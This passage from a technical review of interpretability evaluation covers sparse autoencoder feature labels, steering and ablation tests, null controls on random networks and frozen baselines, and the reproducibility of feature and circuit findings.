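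The table gives average scores for 1,000 Gemma Scope features with three sets of labels.

| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Activating passages, improved prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Tokens that the direction promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Better prompts improved all three input measures but did not change faithfulness. (Another table in the paper gives 0.17 instead of 0.21 for both of the first two sets.) Labels based on promoted tokens raised faithfulness for the same features, so some of the shortfall comes from the labels. But 0.29 is still low, and many of these features may have little effect that a short label could describe.

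Puri and colleagues also report faithfulness of only about 0.01 for ordinary neurons in Gemma 2. This doesn't show that SAE features are better for steering, because the team multiplied each neuron's current activation but scaled SAE features from their maximum activation, which is usually a much stronger intervention.

### A dictionary built from known concepts

These scores would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a dictionary known to be good. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) built one for a single task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced the attention heads involved (the components that move information between tokens) and found that three facts matter: the name to predict, the repeated name,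 and which of the two comes first.

Makelov and colleagues compute a direction for each possible value of each fact. For the name Mary, it is the average activation over sentences whose answer is Mary, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{answer}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They then approximate any activation as the overall average plus three such directions. They call this a supervised dictionary because it is built from known concepts that an SAE has to learn without supervision. Three tests compare it with SAEs.

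1. Approximation. They replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. They also do the reverse, removing the reconstruction and keeping the average and the error, to see whether the dictionary missed anything the task needs.
2. Control. They try to change one fact, such as the name to predict, by editing a few features. They choose the features by how much they contribute to the activation, ignoring labels.
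3. Interpretation. They choose the features by their labels instead and check whether editing them has the effect that the labels imply.

The second and third tests together distinguish bad features from bad labels. The problem is in the dictionary if no small set of features can change the name, and in the labels if some small set can but the features labelled with that name can't. An SAE can pass without finding the same directions as the supervised dictionary, so the comparison is fair to dictionaries that divide a concept differently.

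The supervised dictionary passed all three tests. SAEs also contained interpretable features for the task, and gated and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary on control. However, the SAEs that came this close at editing the facts had been trained on sentences from the task itself. Most atlases use SAEs trained on general text, so this result is closer to a best case. The method also needs someone to work out the relevant concepts for each new task, and few tasks have been studied as much as this one.

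### Do dictionaries with better labels steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 90 SAEs to test whether label scores on inputs, which take little compute, also predict success at steering. They trained five SAE designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with about 16,000 features per SAE.

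Their interpretability score is the detection score from SAEBench. For the steering score, they amplified 100 features per SAE while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

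A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a feature gets no credit for merely filling the answer with its concept. The team chose the amplification strength on five instructions and scored it on five others, which avoids the upward bias in FADE's faithfulness metric.

They compared the 90 SAEs in pairs and asked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

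Sparsity may explain part of even this weak link. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar numbers of active features, the average $\tau_b$ fell to 0.17, and its interval included zero. The link was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries, where $\tau_b$ was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token. It was −0.22 with about 520 active features, but each level had only 15 SAEs, so this could be noise.

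They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. This is a reason to measure features' effect on the output directly when choosing them for steering.

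The study compares whole dictionaries, so it can't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same dictionary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite some evidence against assuming that it does. Paulo and colleagues found that several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score.

### Well-recovered features that never activate

A feature can also fail at an earlier stage if it matches a known direction almost perfectly but never activates when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, calls such features causally inert. The paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026, mostly studies a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on this model and matched each known feature to the SAE feature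 with the most similar decoder direction. Bal counted a known feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features were inert in a poor SAE, but the paper's figures don't support that. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and the paper identifies only one of those 17 as passing the 0.90 bar. SAEs with the same setting as that SAE recovered 11% of the 22 features on average, or two or three, so most of the 17 can't have been recovered features.

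Bal later repeated the experiment with all randomness fixed. Two of 22 recovered features were inert in the good SAE (9%), and three of 18 were inert in the poor one (17%). The poor SAE's recovery rate was 11% in the original experiment and 82% in the repeat, with the same setting, so these counts describe individual training runs, not stable rates.

The toy model had stored some pairs of features along one axis with opposite signs, as in the usual example of superposition. The SAE learned one feature per axis, and because a feature's strength can't be negative, it was active for one member of the pair and never for the other. Both still counted as recovered because the matching ignored the sign, turning a cosine of −0.9997 into 0.9997. This explains all five inert features in the repeated experiment. Keeping the sign would have excluded them, and the same caution applies to Song and colleagues'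 PW-MCC, which also ignores signs.

Ablating the matched SAE features had no effect on the missing members, because the features were already at zero for them. But when Bal steered the features to negative values, the outputs for the missing members rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching feature, which was inert in one case. With so few cases, the true rate of inert matches could be from under 1% to 58%. Bal checked only the last token of each prompt, so a feature active only on earlier tokens would have counted as inert.

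### Steering outside the normal range

Bal's negative strengths are an extreme case of a general problem with steering tests. In normal use, the model never receives a negative strength, and a very large positive one can be almost as far from what it does receive. If the decoder direction happens to point towards certain output tokens, strong enough steering will produce them, whether or not the model ever uses the direction that way. A pass therefore shows what the direction can do at high strength. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the steering may have ruined the text before the concept could appear.

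The studies above only partly address this. Equal KL divergence makes the comparison between features fair, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure it on one next-token prediction, and the effect can build up over 25 tokens. Wang and colleagues' fluency rating penalises broken text, but fluent text can still come from activations that never occur naturally. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether the steered text is grammatical or meaningful. A stricter test would keep the feature within the strengths it reaches on ordinary text and report the result at every strength, not just the best one.

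Ablation avoids most of the problem because it sets the feature to zero, which is its value on most tokens anyway. If the model then gets worse at legal citations in real court judgments, it was using the feature for them. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's ability to write French, but the model could still understand it. A successful test supports only a label about the behaviour it measured, so "writing in French" would be a better label here than "French".

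A failed ablation is much weaker evidence. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a chat model can adopt, gives two reasons. Several features may carry the same information, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model can also recover the information from other tokens, where different features carry it. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed a behaviour the researchers already knew it was tied to, so they steered features in both directions instead. Ablating a group of related features together at every relevant token would address both problems.

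Strong steering can exaggerate a feature's role, while ablation can understate it. The evidence for feature 4,117's label would be most convincing if moderate amplification produced citations, ablation made real citations harder for the model to predict, and both effects were larger than for features with similar labels. If only amplification works, the label describes an effect that steering can produce, but we still don't know whether the model relies on the feature when it writes citations without intervention.

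## Whether the checks fail when there is nothing to find

A score supports a claim only if it would probably have been lower had the claim been false. Suppose the publishers of feature 4,117 present its label score of 0.86 as evidence that the model learned to represent legal citations. Suppose also that 60% of features that reflect learning score at least 0.86. If 50% of features from an untrained network also score that high, the result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 60/50 = 1.2, and someone who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it about 55% likely. If only 5% of features from an untrained network score that high, the odds rise by a factor of 12, and the same person should think the claim 92% likely.

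In a null control, the team runs the whole check where there is nothing to find, such as on a network with random weights, and records the score.

The best-known example is a 2009 brain-imaging study, recounted in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and at a 5% threshold about one test in 20 succeeds by chance. A statistical correction removes that error, but it doesn't help when a score is well above chance in a trained network and just as high in a random one.

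*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes an early null control for neural networks. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the old. For a classifier that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient explanation is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. In another test, they trained the classifier on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some methods, including guided backpropagation, depend on neither the weights nor the training data. A map from such a method can't explain what the classifier learned, even if it looks sensible. *Towards falsifiable interpretability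 research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) made the same criticism of interpretability in general and asked researchers to state hypotheses that a test could refute.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at every layer of the smaller models and every second or fourth layer of the larger ones. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active per token. They compared the trained model with four altered versions.

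- Re-randomised, including embeddings: Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the mean and variance of the original. The embeddings are the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.
- Re-randomised, excluding embeddings: the same, except that the model keeps its trained input and output embeddings.
- Step 0: the weights that Pythia had before any training.
- Noise control: the model keeps its trained weights, but each token receives a new random vector every time it occurs, so the activations contain no information about the words.

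For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The noise control scored close to chance, as it should. All three random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control, and for Pythia 6.9B their curves overlapped the trained model's. Explained variance followed the same broad pattern. Loss recovered can't be used in this comparison because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the reconstruction.

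The result held in a subset of models when Heap and colleagues trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and on Pythia 160M when they changed the dictionary's size and sparsity. It was weaker in small models, where the random versions had relatively low label scores. On Pythia 1B, they trained a dictionary with only twice as many features as dimensions and four features active per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its label scores were about the same. Label scores do respond to some defects, since they fell sharply at later layers when an SAE was trained on only a million tokens.

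The features themselves differed more than their scores did. Many features of the random networks were active on a single word. Heap and colleagues measured this by token entropy. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. In bits, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the expectation that later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise.

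High entropy alone does not show that a feature is good, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Its features were active on unrelated tokens, and no label could describe them. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high label score. These features were active on many different tokens, and their labels could still be used to predict which ones.

Some of the sampled features illustrate the difference. A layer 12 feature in the step-0 network was active on "trainers", both in a text about tennis coaching and in an advertisement for Asics shoes. A layer 8 feature in the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. But the sample is small, and the trained model also had simple features, such as one at layer 0 that was active on "Security" in all its top examples.

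### Why random networks have readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, and their toy models give each some support. One is that text already has a sparse structure and a random network preserves it. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of concept strengths, the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

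$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions are new, but $z$ is unchanged, so an SAE trained on $Wx$ could still find the same concepts.

The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, then trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. The SAEs trained on the inputs needed far less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise. That difference nearly disappeared for the SAEs trained on the outputs, so the network's output looked fairly sparse for both kinds of input.

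Created sparsity alone can't easily explain the label scores, because a label describes text and a feature scores well only if its activity follows the text. When Heap and colleagues broke the link between tokens and vectors in the noise control, the scores fell to near chance. That control used trained weights, so it is only indirect evidence about random ones. The link survives in the random networks because each token has its own fixed vector, which the residual stream carries forward while the layers add to it.

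One objection to this comparison is that a random network given English text is not much like a dead salmon, because the structure of English is present in its activations. If a feature is active on the word "small" and its label is "the word small", the label is true and should get a high score. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs might be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.

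The objection is right about the labels, but a good label still doesn't show that the model learned the feature. A high score for feature 4,117 can be evidence that the feature is active on legal citations, but it is poor evidence that training produced the feature, because an SAE could find a feature for the section sign (§) in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this error as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim.

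The right null therefore depends on the claim. To show that training produced a feature, a team needs to compare the trained network with a fully random one. To show that the layers produced it rather than the embeddings, the team should keep the trained embeddings and randomise the rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes reinitialising a single block of the network, or using checkpoints from partway through training, which could show when a feature appeared. It calls success against such nulls a low bar, because a finding can pass the test and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the trained network equally well.

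### When the true features are known

With artificial data, researchers can check whether the usual scores drop when a dictionary has the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (first posted in February 2026 and later revised), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues use one test with 3,200 equally common directions in 100 dimensions and a second, more realistic test. In the second, the most common directions appear in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. Both tests have about 20 directions active at a time.

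Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. These were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The recovered 9% of directions were almost all among the most common, which helps explain how the dictionary reached 71% explained variance. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all occurrences, so a dictionary containing only those can describe much of the data. It would be nearly useless to someone looking for a rare feature, and explained variance would not reveal the problem.

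Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated. With 100 active features, TopK explained 95% of the variance and JumpReLU 89%. The average best cosine similarity with the true directions was 0.83 for TopK and 0.50 for JumpReLU.

### Freezing part of the dictionary

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues stopped part of the SAE from learning. If the scores depend on what that part learns, they should fall. The main tests used three baselines on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of training text.

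- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

According to the abstract, these baselines match fully trained SAEs on three measures. The baselines' label score is 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. Their probing accuracy, which measures how well a single feature can sort texts by a concept such as sentiment or programming language, is 0.69, compared with 0.72. Their editing score is 0.73, compared with 0.72. This score measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language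 spoken there.

The three baseline scores come from more than one baseline. The 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 is from the soft-frozen decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features per token.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
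| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained dictionary in every column. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for significance at this layer, at Gemma's layer 19 and at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. A small difference in accuracy can also be a large relative difference in error rate. At Gemma's layer 19, probes using five features misclassified 10% of texts with a trained BatchTopK SAE and 17% with the best baseline.

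An edit that does nothing still gets an editing score of 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes (0) and how often the other facts stay the same (1). At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. One Llama baseline explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. In those two settings, the baselines match the trained SAEs mainly because no dictionary edits facts well, so only the results at Gemma's layer 12 offer a meaningful comparison.

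### How random is the soft-frozen dictionary?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on labels and editing, so the claim that random baselines do as well depends largely on how random it is. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. A decoder direction at that limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is a direction at right angles to it, both of length one. Training is free to choose $u$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so the feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction the model uses. If the directions were fixed, the best of 73,728 random ones would typically have a cosine of only about 0.10.

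Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within reach of any of the random starts is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the baseline can't be learning meaningful directions. But the calculation is about reaching a direction exactly. It doesn't rule out a learned direction that has a cosine of 0.6 with the true one, which may be enough to make an edit work.

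The results suggest that this partial freedom matters for editing. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18°, lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. With completely fixed directions from the same kind of random start, the score was 0.56. The probing scores for these three settings hardly differed, at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.67 respectively. That makes sense, because probing uses only the features' activations, not their decoder directions.

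Labels also depend on when a feature is active, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder learns without restriction, so its good label scores don't show that labels fit random features equally well. The frozen encoder is the fairer null for labels because it randomises the directions that decide when each feature is active. Its scores were lower, with only about 30% of features above 0.7, whereas the trained BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.90. The 30% is still a warning, because it shows that some random projections of the activations are interpretable enough to get labels that score well.

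The soft-frozen dictionary would probably fail a seed-agreement check. If two runs start a feature from unrelated random directions and it turns as far as allowed towards the same target in both, the two final directions have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other, far below the usual threshold of 0.7.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has narrowed its conclusion since February. The original abstract ended with the claim that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised abstract, as listed by the ICML conference, concludes that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The evidence from language models supports only the narrower conclusion, because if a metric can't tell good features from bad ones, equal scores can't show that the trained SAE's features are bad.

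The same reasoning weakens Korznikov and colleagues' remark in the appendix that TopK's advantage on artificial data does not carry over to real activations. Their evidence is that frozen TopK dictionaries also scored close to the trained one, but they measured this with the metrics whose value is in doubt.

### Nulls that nothing can beat

A null control can also be too strict. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes how this happens with random directions that have the same covariance as the activations, which would also be the stricter baseline for seed agreement. In Qwen2.5 7B, a single dimension held 59% of the variance, and nearly all the random directions lined up with it. The 95th percentile of the cosine between them was 0.995, so even an excellent match would have looked like chance. The paper's remedy is to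 rescale every dimension to the same variance before comparing.

A positive control, a case where the check ought to succeed, can reveal the problem. If the check fails there, its failure elsewhere is not informative. In OLMo 3, another open language model, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions for moral content lay in a subspace built from other directions of the same kind. At the token where the model starts its reply, the tested directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score for any other direction at that token would therefore not have shown that it was unrelated to moral content. These cases come from a single research programme, and each problem appeared in only one or two models, but the precaution takes little effort. For feature dictionaries, the positive control can be artificial data with known directions or a supervised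 dictionary like the one Makelov and colleagues built.

### A minimal protocol

Korznikov and colleagues provide a checklist for anyone who uses standard metrics to argue that a new SAE design learns meaningful features.

1. Train all three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Draw the frozen decoder's directions with the covariance of the activations, and the starting directions of the other two baselines uniformly.
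2. Score the new SAE and the baselines on every metric that the argument relies on.
3. Use several seeds where feasible, to see whether the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately, without reducing them to a single pass or fail.

Each of their runs took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so three baselines with three seeds each would add about 108 hours. Most teams that train dictionaries of this size have enough compute for that.

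The baselines need checking too. The Llama dictionary that explained none of the variance was a frozen decoder with exactly the recommended starting directions, and any SAE would look good compared with it. The protocol also has no step with a randomised model, so it can't test whether a feature reflects what the model learned. A team could add one by training an SAE on a re-randomised copy of the model. The atlas page for feature 4,117 could then show the feature's score of 0.86 alongside the share of features from the random copy that score at least as high.

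### Which checks tell the cases apart

The table compares each null with the fully trained case. It draws on results from Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues, and on Gerasimov and colleagues' test of seed agreement on random weights.

| Check | Randomised model | Partly frozen dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Similar in many settings | Significantly lower in 30 of 30 comparisons |
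| Label score | Similar in larger models, lower in the smallest | Similar with a soft-frozen decoder, much lower with a frozen encoder |
| Label score together with token entropy | Different | No result |
| Seed agreement | Much lower | No result |
| Probing with one feature | No result | Significantly lower in 21 of 30 comparisons |
| Editing | No result | Significantly lower in 20 of 30, but with little room to differ in two of three settings |

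Explained variance separates the frozen dictionaries so reliably because training optimises it directly. That reliability doesn't make it a test of whether the features are correct.

Label scores have separated trained from random models in other studies. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found a clear difference in one-layer transformers, and a study of chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Their explanation for the chess result is that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, so the sparse structure of the input doesn't line up with meaning as it often does in language. Whether label scores separate trained from random models may therefore depend on the data as well as the model, so a team can't assume that someone else's control on chess or a small transformer applies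 to its own dictionary.

Token entropy and seed agreement are the most promising checks against a randomised model, but entropy would penalise a feature that correctly represents a single word, and the evidence on seed agreement comes only from GPT-2. Output tests should also distinguish a trained model from a randomised one, because amplifying a feature in a random network will not make it write about legal citations. The test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues already includes a different kind of null, two random features.

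## Reproducibility: the same files, a new run, a different analyst

If the publishers of feature 4,117 call their results reproducible, they could mean any of three things.

- Recomputation: another team runs the released code on the released files and gets the reported numbers.
- Retraining: another team follows the recipe, trains a new dictionary and reaches the same findings.
- Reanalysis: another team makes other defensible choices of data, metric and threshold, and still reaches the same conclusion.

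Success at one kind of reproduction doesn't guarantee success at another. Matching the published numbers doesn't show that a newly trained dictionary would contain the same feature. Conversely, if the publishers lost their evaluation script, nobody could recompute the feature's label score, even if every new dictionary contained the feature.

| Goal | What another team needs |
|---|---|
| Recomputation | The exact model version and layer; the dictionary's weights; the evaluation text; the lists of sampled features and passages; the labels; the version, prompt and recorded answers of the labelling and scoring models; the code, library versions and seeds |
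| Retraining | All of the above, plus the training text and its order; the method for collecting and rescaling activations; the training code with every setting and seed; a definition of "the same finding" |
| Reanalysis | Everything for recomputation, plus scores for each feature and passage, not just averages; the settings that the publishers tried and dropped; a conclusion precise enough for another result to contradict |

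### The same numbers from the same files

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench as a shared protocol, with deterministic metrics and a single script that runs every evaluation. They released more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, so other teams can check the published scores or test a new dictionary the same way. For label scores, the protocol specifies the text (2 million tokens from The Pile, a public collection), the sample (1,000 features that aren't dead), the judge (GPT-4o mini) and the mix of test passages.

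In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, evaluated a Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different seeds and compared nine average scores with the published ones. Eight were within 0.012 of the published score, and the ninth differed by 0.042. Three of the differences are larger than the standard deviation of the repeated runs, although Chanin describes all nine as well within it. For example, the published label score is 0.828, while the new runs averaged 0.820 with a standard deviation of 0.003. However, a single run can easily be more than one standard deviation from the average, and none of the nine differences is clearly too large to be chance.

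The audit shows why the code and settings have to be exact. An update to a standard software library changed the format of one value, which made SAEBench's editing test crash until Chanin patched it. Chanin also ran a smaller version of the label test on the same dictionary, with 200 sampled features instead of 1,000, and the average score was 0.790 instead of 0.820. A smaller sample adds noise but shouldn't lower the average by that much, so some other setting may have differed too.

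Errors can also enter between the results file and the paper. The text of the SAEBench paper gives a running time of 65 minutes per dictionary after 107 minutes of setup, but its table gives 110 and 152 minutes. Both differences are 45 minutes, the time the table lists for the editing test, so the text probably dates from before that test was added to the total.

Reblitz-Richardson's September 2026 note on calibrating interpretability measurements includes a system for preventing such errors. Each figure comes with a data file and a script that redraws it. A manifest lists every number in the note with its origin, the figure or table it supports and a content hash (a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file changes). The release also records the model identifiers, layers and seeds, and a public archive holds the underlying arrays. The same system would work for a feature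 dictionary.

Reproducing a number can't show that it measures the right thing. In an earlier paper, Reblitz-Richardson reported that a measure of fragility was 7 to 15 times as high in a model's late layers as in its early ones. After correcting for the larger activations in late layers, the ratio fell to about 2. Anyone who recomputed the original figure would have got the same result. Reblitz-Richardson says the mistake was found through a fresh reading of the results after publication, not through the written protocol.

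### When the model is proprietary

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues trained their largest one on GPT-4. Neither model's weights are public. Outsiders can apply the methods to an open model, but they can't check whether a particular GPT-4 feature is active on a Bible verse, for example. Success on an open model is evidence that the method works, but it isn't evidence that the published features are correct.

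The company could release activations instead of the model. For a model with 2,304 dimensions and two bytes per number, the activations for one million tokens take up 4.6 gigabytes. Those for the 500 million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues used to train each dictionary would take up 2.3 terabytes. With the matching text and the dictionary, outsiders could recompute the explained variance, test labels on inputs and train a second dictionary. They couldn't measure loss recovered or run steering and ablation tests, because those require the rest of the model. They would also have to trust that the activations came from the model the company named.

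A dictionary for an open model has a similar problem if the judge is proprietary. SAEBench, for example, uses GPT-4o mini, and nobody could repeat the judgements if OpenAI changed or withdrew that model. Publishing each of the judge's answers would at least let others recompute the score. Rescoring a sample with an open model would show how much the result depends on the judge.

### The same findings from a new run

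The name of an SAE design doesn't specify how the SAE was trained, and the training procedure can change the results. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than newer designs. After they switched to a newer procedure for training ReLU SAEs, these had the most absorption of all. They believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead features. In the final procedure, the decoder's starting weights are a transposed copy of the encoder's, which they found important for avoiding dead features.

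The two teams also need to agree on what counts as the same finding. In seed-agreement tests, a new run seldom recovers every feature, but an average score or a ranking of designs might still hold. Chanin tested rankings by training four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and scoring them on 34 metrics. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven metrics, four of which measure reconstruction.

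On nine of the other 27 metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a metric ranked the variants at random, this would happen 37.5% of the time ($\frac{4 \times 3 \times 2}{4^3}$), or on about ten of the 27. On those nine metrics, a team that trained each variant once could report a best variant that would change with the next seed.

### The same conclusion from other choices

A multiverse analysis keeps the dataset and question fixed and varies the reasonable choices of analysis (*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied 3,072 combinations of choices to one earlier study. Only six matched the original on all four outcomes, and about a third supported the opposite of at least one original claim.

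Writing down every choice may not explain why analysts disagree. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study by Breznau and colleagues (2022) in which independent teams analysed the same question. The choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the teams' results.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) brought this approach to interpretability. It covers circuits rather than dictionaries. A circuit is a subset of a model's connections that supposedly carries out a task. The model is GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections, and the task, also used by Makelov and colleagues, is to complete the sentence about Mary and John with the right name.

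Mahale preregistered the study by posting a timestamped analysis plan in a public repository before the main run. The plan specified which choices to vary, the code for interpreting each circuit and the criteria for each result. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. Under the plan, the explanations would count as unstable if the flip rate and its entire 95% interval were above 0.20.

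To define a flip, the code turns each circuit into a short statement about where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two analyses flip if they produce different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses produce statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

This is the probability that two analyses drawn at random disagree.

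The plan had 18,480 combinations of seven choices, all from published software. One of the seven methods for ranking connections crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met their own threshold. The other 7,561 had a flip rate of 0.7316 (95% interval 0.7247 to 0.7380). With nine possible statements, the rate can't be much above 0.89. The most common statement described a distributed circuit in early layers (41%), and the next most common described a sparse circuit in late layers (28%).

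Mahale then calculated the flip rate among analyses that agreed on one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Options planned | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Method of removing a connection | 7 | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Objective for ranking connections | 7 | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Threshold for selecting a circuit | 3 | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Type of altered prompt used for comparison | 4 | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
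| Prompt variant | 2 | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Seed for sampling prompts | 5 | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

Even if everyone used the same metric, two analyses would still disagree 59% of the time, so standardizing that one choice would leave most of the disagreement in place.

Circuit size matters more than any of these choices. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate was 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits of matching sizes, so real circuits carry some information. But the 0.2746 rate is this low only because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same statement. At each smaller size, the rate was between 0.34 and 0.58.

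Different circuits might be equivalent versions of one mechanism, which would make their disagreement matter less. Mahale checked whether the circuits solved the same examples. After accounting for their overall accuracy, the circuits agreed barely more than expected by chance.

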